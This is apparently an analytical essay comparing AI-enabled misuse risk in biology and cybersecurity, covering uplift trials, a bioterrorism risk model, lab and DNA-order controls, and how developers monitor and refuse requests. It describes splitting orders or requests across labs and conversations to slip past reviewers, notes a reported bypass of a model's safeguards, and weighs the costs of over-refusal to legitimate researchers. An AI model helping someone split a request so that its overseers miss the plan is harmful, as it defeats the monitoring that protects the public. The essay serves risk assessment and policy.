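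Scores are lower when the model has to decide for itself how to analyze the data, as in LabBench. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, scored 21.6% on a test of complete genetic analyses, which include checking the data and correcting for problems. OpenAI's page compares it with GPT-5.5, so newer models may well do better.

### Whether beginners gain as much as experts

The brewer looking for one faulty step among ten needs 6 − 5f batches on average to find it, where f is the chance that the first guess is right. Each rise of ten percentage points in f therefore saves half a batch, whether the brewer is a beginner or an expert.

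So the person whose guesses improve more saves more batches. A beginner who guesses at random is right 10% of the time and has more room to improve. An expert might be right 50% of the time, but can tell the model that the yeast was slow to start or that the tubing was new. If the model raises the expert to 80% and the beginner, who gives a vaguer account, to 30%, the expert saves one and a half batches and the beginner saves one. With a better model whose questions drew out the right details, the beginner could save more than the expert.

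Nobody seems to have run the trial that would settle this, with beginners and experts each diagnosing their own failures with and without a model. The little evidence available, from the picture uploads in the Active Site trial and the one-sentence hint in LabBench, slightly favours the experts. Moulange says some doctoral students find the help transformational, but they already know how to work in a laboratory. He also says he knows of no regular survey of how much AI helps scientists.

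### Two forecasts

Moulange thinks the hands-on barrier is weakening. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that the virology test refutes the claim that nobody could ever overcome the tacit knowledge barrier, and he worries that many security experts haven't heard of the test. He concedes that a written test can't cover physical skills such as pouring a gel, and that people take time to start using models' capabilities. He also thinks AI could help today with some of the mistakes Aum Shinrikyo made. That is probably true of the technical mistakes, but the cult also ignored the fact that its mice stayed healthy, and a correct diagnosis doesn't help a group that won't act on bad news.

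Sceptics have heard such forecasts before. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that people keep inferring that biological weapons must be easy to make because the equipment has ordinary uses and anyone can buy it. She thinks this reasoning comes from nuclear weapons, where access to materials and technology matters more, and that it leads people to overlook what holds biological programmes back. A 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service contrasts AI developers' optimism about biology with the views of people who play down what current systems can do, including the Nobel prize-winning chemist Jennifer Doudna. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, it said that the model was not meant to replace expert judgement or real-world validation, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

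The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI that had learned from thousands of experiments, could eventually pass on skills that now take years to learn. A reader with laboratory experience replied that the essay exaggerates today's barrier, because most liquid handling needs only basic coordination. The results of the beginners who managed cell culture in eight weeks are evidence for that reader's view.

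People mostly disagree about how soon physical testing will become cheaper and faster, and how much of the work this will cover. Past failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date. They are a weaker reason to expect no change, because earlier tools made particular steps easier but left people to work out why an experiment had failed, and AI models are starting to help with that too. One measure of progress is how long experts take to set up a new procedure in an automated laboratory. While setup takes months, machines will mostly repeat work that somebody has already mastered. If it falls to a day, the case that physical work will stay at a disadvantage to software will be much weaker.

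### Testing in somebody else's laboratory

For now, most people who want this kind of testing have to buy it from a company, which can check both the customer and the order. A programmer can test code at home without any such check. This difference will shrink if the testing machines become cheap enough for individuals to own.

Hired laboratories also create new gaps in oversight. SIPRI warns that they pose challenges for export controls, and a customer abroad can use the equipment without importing it. Olvera expects that no legitimate automated laboratory would carry out the most dangerous steps, but notes that this assumes proper regulation, which isn't yet in place. Gault (2026) points out in *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener*, a prototype from a research hackathon, that oversight is harder when reviewers look at single steps or ingredients instead of the whole experiment. A customer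 can split an order among several laboratories, much as a user splits a request among several conversations, so that each company reviews only a harmless-looking piece.

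## Where protection against split requests matters most

A laboratory that sees only one piece of an order and an AI developer that sees only one piece of a plan must both choose which harmless-looking requests to examine most closely, because neither has the staff to investigate every customer. Fragments of code are much easier to join than fragments of laboratory work, but this does not by itself make software the top priority. How easily fragments join affects only one of the three quantities that determine how much harm an AI model adds.

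### Attempts, chances and harm

The three quantities multiply:

added harm = number of attempts × rise in the chance of success × harm per success.

The rise in the chance of success is a form of uplift. Composability and quick checks matter because they make it larger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people attempt some computer crime each year, a model raises each person's chance of success by 0.3, and each success does one unit of harm. The model adds 1,000 × 0.3 × 1 = 300 units of expected harm. Suppose also that one group attempts to make a physical weapon that year, and the model raises its chance of success by only 0.001, but a success would do a million units of harm. Here the model adds 1 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units. Although each computer criminal gets 300 times as much help as the group does, the group accounts for more than three-quarters of the added harm.

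That ranking could easily change. If the group's chance rose by 0.0002 instead of 0.001, the weapon would add 200 units and computer crime would rank first. Distinguishing between those two figures would require a trial with thousands of participants, and the Active Site trial had 153.

The timing of the harm also differs. Computer crime does roughly 300 units of extra damage every year, while the weapon does none in almost every year and a million units about once in a thousand years. People who accept all these numbers could still disagree about which to prevent first, because a society can repair steady damage but may not recover from a catastrophe.

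An additional reviewer may prevent more harm by working on the category with the smaller total harm. A safeguard that stopped half the computer crime would prevent 150 of 300 units of harm, while one that stopped a twentieth of the weapon attempts would prevent 50 of 1,000.

### An estimate for a lone attacker

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses estimates in place of invented numbers for one kind of biological attack. In this attack, one to five people with no state or terrorist organisation behind them make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

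His model multiplies six quantities: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory, what share could carry out the rest of the plan without the authorities stopping them, how many would try each year, how likely a release is to become an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. He makes separate estimates for biologists with laboratory doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else.

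Righetti then asks what would happen if AI crossed two thresholds. One is a controlled trial in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, from about 1% to 11%. The other is a study in which graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". (In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.)

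| | Today's baseline | After AI crosses both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90% range | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |
| Reviewers' median yearly chance | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Reviewers' median expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The ranges are so wide that the top of the baseline range is higher than the central estimate for the more dangerous case. Expected deaths are an average over many years, most of which would have no such epidemic. At 1.0% a year, one would happen about once a century.

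The estimate assumes that a model crosses the thresholds and that nobody adds safeguards in response. It doesn't show that any model has crossed them. The Active Site trial found no clear gain from the models of mid-2025, though it used separate tasks instead of the end-to-end test that Righetti describes.

Some of the added risk comes from extra attempts rather than more competent ones. Righetti assumes that if people learned how much AI helps, graduates and the general public would be twice as likely to try. Without that assumption, his central values give a yearly chance of about 0.6% instead of 1.0%. In his model, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less likely to try.

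The average death toll of 2.5 million per epidemic is also uncertain. Righetti bases it on historical data from natural epidemics, and much of the average comes from a small chance of an enormous one.

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model after reading Righetti's reasoning, which may have drawn their answers towards his. Even so, the experts' median estimate of expected deaths rose by only 2,000 a year, from 5,000 to 7,000. Righetti's estimate of the increase, the quantity that matters most for setting priorities, was 12,000, six times as large.

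Righetti values 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. If a successful computer intrusion cost its victim $1 million on average (another invented figure), AI would have to add about 100,000 successful intrusions a year to do as much harm. Using the experts' figures, it would have to add about 17,500. Anthropic's case reports don't show how many successes AI has added, so we can't tell from them which total is larger. The average cost of an intrusion may also mislead, because an attack on a power grid could do far more damage than an ordinary data theft. Righetti leaves out states, larger groups and other biological weapons, so his figure probably understates the overall biological risk.

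His model is more useful for showing how the terms interact. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to try rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. Because the terms are multiplied, halving any one of them for everybody halves the total, so defenders can work on whichever is easiest to reduce.

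### The case for watching cyber first

Attackers already split computer intrusions into smaller tasks and combine the results. They try often, quickly turn the fragments into working tools, and seldom have to buy anything from a supplier who might ask questions. A developer that reviews many requests together may be the only outsider able to see the plan before the attack reaches a victim.

Frequent attacks also help developers improve their monitoring. Anthropic could study 832 banned accounts, but a developer trying to learn what a biological plot looks like has very few examples.

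OpenAI's risk ratings support giving cyber more attention. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three models in that family High for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means the model, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. The rating describes what a model can do and gives little indication of how many people will misuse it or how much damage they'll cause.

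The main objection is that the fragments look like ordinary programming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor examines a million programmers' accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers. If it catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, reviewers receive 90 guilty accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. An equally accurate monitor examining 10,000 biologists, one of them dangerous, would flag about 100 innocent people. The share of false alarms is about the same, but a small team could investigate 100 biologists properly, while investigating 10,000 programmers would take a large department.

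This is a reason to make monitoring in cyber more accurate rather than abandon it. Reviewing an honest programmer's account harms them much less than refusing the work, provided the reviewer doesn't suspend the account before investigating. Blunter measures are easier for a developer to justify in biology.

### The case for watching biology first

In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic includes chemical and biological weapons among the catastrophic risks it covers but gives cyberattacks no category of their own. Among chemical and biological threats, it gives priority to biological ones that could cause a pandemic. It argues that even a modest rise in the risk would matter, that robust defences are harder to build against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, and that a biological attack might come without warning.

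It uses the same reasoning to rank other weapons. Chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to detect them. Nuclear and radiological weapons depend more on access to materials, so knowledge from a model speeds up their development less.

A company whose monitoring misses one computer intrusion can study it and catch the next, but a developer that waited for a biological attack before improving its safeguards might be too late. The case for acting early also gets stronger as physical testing gets cheaper. SecureBio argues in *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* that governments should prepare now for a large jump in AI's biological ability, like the one Mythos brought in cyber. It notes that some newer models score lower than older ones because they refuse risky questions, but the overall trend is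 still upwards.

However, when a large harm is multiplied by a very small chance, the total depends almost entirely on that chance, which nobody has measured. The reviewers' disagreement with Righetti shows how much such totals can vary. Beginners in the laboratory trials also struggled with much easier work. A developer that treated every possible catastrophe as decisive could end up refusing most biology requests.

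People with laboratory experience may be a greater concern than beginners. Anthropic's September misuse report describes five cases in which researchers or research programmes in regions Anthropic doesn't serve used Claude for biology that could have both medical and harmful uses. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. People who work in a laboratory already have equipment, colleagues and practice, so the difficulty of recombining laboratory fragments protects least against them. There are far fewer of them than beginners, but they are much more likely to succeed.

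Two of the cases involved toxins, and Anthropic's filters mostly let that work through. This was deliberate, because Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices from making known weapons. The company concluded that no filter can reliably identify a person's intent in such technical work, and that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users. A search of 30 days' activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, so a blanket refusal would mostly have blocked harmless work even in this selected group.

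### Controls on what people have to buy

Making a physical weapon requires materials and equipment, which often have to be ordered from somebody. This gives defenders an opportunity to intervene that they don't have with software. Batalis, in *AI and Biorisk*, a 2023 explainer for a Georgetown University research centre, points out that a biological design from an AI tool is a digital prediction and harms nobody until someone produces it. She recommends several layers of protection, from monitoring certain materials to training researchers in biosafety. One layer is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which companies make to a customer's specification. Screening is meant to stop dangerous sequences from reaching people with no good reason to have them.

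Such controls work whether a customer developed the plan with a well-guarded AI model, an open model, or a library, because the supplier can refuse the dangerous order in each case. Monitoring by one AI developer can affect only customers who used its well-guarded model. Batalis also wants clearer rules on research that makes pathogens more dangerous, since existing policies don't adequately define which work they cover. Clearer rules would reduce risks unrelated to AI.

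How much defenders can rely on these controls depends on the weapon. They are most useful for nuclear weapons, where the essential materials are scarce and have few ordinary uses. The controls did little to stop Aum Shinrikyo from buying what it needed for sarin. Biological weapons fall in between, and Righetti rates obtaining the materials as only a medium obstacle, easier to overcome than the laboratory work. Many of the experts he interviewed described several imperfect barriers that each stop some people, and he found no single step that would block every attempt.

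Monitoring and supplier controls work better together, as long as they don't both miss the same people. A government institute with a real laboratory might satisfy both an AI company and a supplier, so the second check may add little against states. It should add more against a lone beginner, who would struggle to explain either their questions to the company or their order to the supplier.

It makes sense to spend more on supplier controls than on monitoring conversations when a weapon needs scarce goods. Software has no equivalent safeguard, because a working program is already the finished product.

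### What refusing costs defenders

A programmer who asks a model to find a flaw may want to exploit it or repair it, and the search is the same either way. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber abilities will also stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix weaknesses.

Refusing software requests is particularly wasteful because quick tests help defenders as well as attackers. A company that finds a flaw can write a repair, rerun all its tests in minutes and send the repaired program to every customer. Vaccine makers, by contrast, need laboratory tests and then trials in people, and they have to manufacture every dose. Slow testing therefore holds back both attackers and defenders in biology, and the defenders may have to start after an outbreak has begun.

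Defenders don't always use the advantage. A repair protects only the organisations that install it, and the British cyber agency found no new weaknesses behind this autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks. But refusing to help people find flaws would not make anybody install repairs sooner.

The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how protection can block more harmless requests. Anthropic runs classifiers that block harmful cyber requests, and it deliberately sets them to block some that are probably harmless too. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and it reduces the number of harmful requests that get through.

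Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls because researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company responded by training a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, the original gap in the safeguards gave attackers almost no extra help, and closing it prevented very little harm while making honest programmers' work harder. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, although a US government testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were very strong.

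Refusals do similar harm in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the organism they want to protect people from. A refusal that delays such work may lead to deaths, but nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited, so developers probably hear less about this harm than about programmers' complaints.

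### How the companies treat the two fields

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for biology first. In 2025 it treated its main GPT-5 reasoning model as High risk in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It later said that it was applying the same principle to cyber, strengthening protections as models approached a dangerous level, and that advanced models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions for Astra's release.

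Anthropic restricted Fable 5 differently in biology and chemistry than in cybersecurity. At the model's June launch, Anthropic said it had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It no longer considered this enough, partly because it had become concerned about well-resourced groups as well as novices. Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry questions to a less capable model. In cybersecurity, the classifiers covered building attacks and related offensive work.

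| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Redirects attack building and other offensive tasks, with a wide safety margin | Redirects most requests |
| Fable 5 after changes in July and August | Stricter, with more false alarms in routine coding | About 85% fewer redirections, mostly for health and teaching questions |
| Fable 5.1 | Allows searches for flaws, but redirects building attacks and testing defences by simulated intrusion | Still redirects research and development in the life sciences |
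| Vetted users | A verification programme for security teams | A separate programme for life scientists |

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic set different limits for cybersecurity and biology. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users can search for flaws but not develop attacks that exploit them, which helps cut interventions by the cyber safeguards by about 60% per session. This limit is sensible because defenders most need to find flaws. In biology, the company restricts a whole profession's ordinary work and makes exceptions for people it has vetted.

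This difference fits the earlier arithmetic. Millions of people write software, so vetting them all would be impractical, and most of what they ask for has little value to an attacker. Professional biologists are fewer and usually belong to institutions that can vouch for them. Under its older safeguards, Anthropic had agreed to exempt up to 10,000 users at one large life sciences company. It now vets people in both fields before giving them access to the most advanced abilities. *Claude Mythos 5.2* says Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity and biology is available only to organisations that have passed through its verification programmes.

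Most of these measures judge one request or one customer at a time. Catching a plan spread over many requests also requires a record of them. In its February report, Anthropic said it had put less emphasis on reviewing past biological and chemical conversations because the results hadn't been useful enough to act on. At the June launch, it began requiring that all traffic to its most capable models, including traffic from business customers, be kept for 30 days. One reason it gave was to detect attacks across many requests.

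Business customers objected to the loss of privacy, so Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the records on storage the customer controls and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. A company may know immediately whether an employee's unusual requests over a week belong to a real project, but it will usually have seen far fewer attacks than Anthropic.
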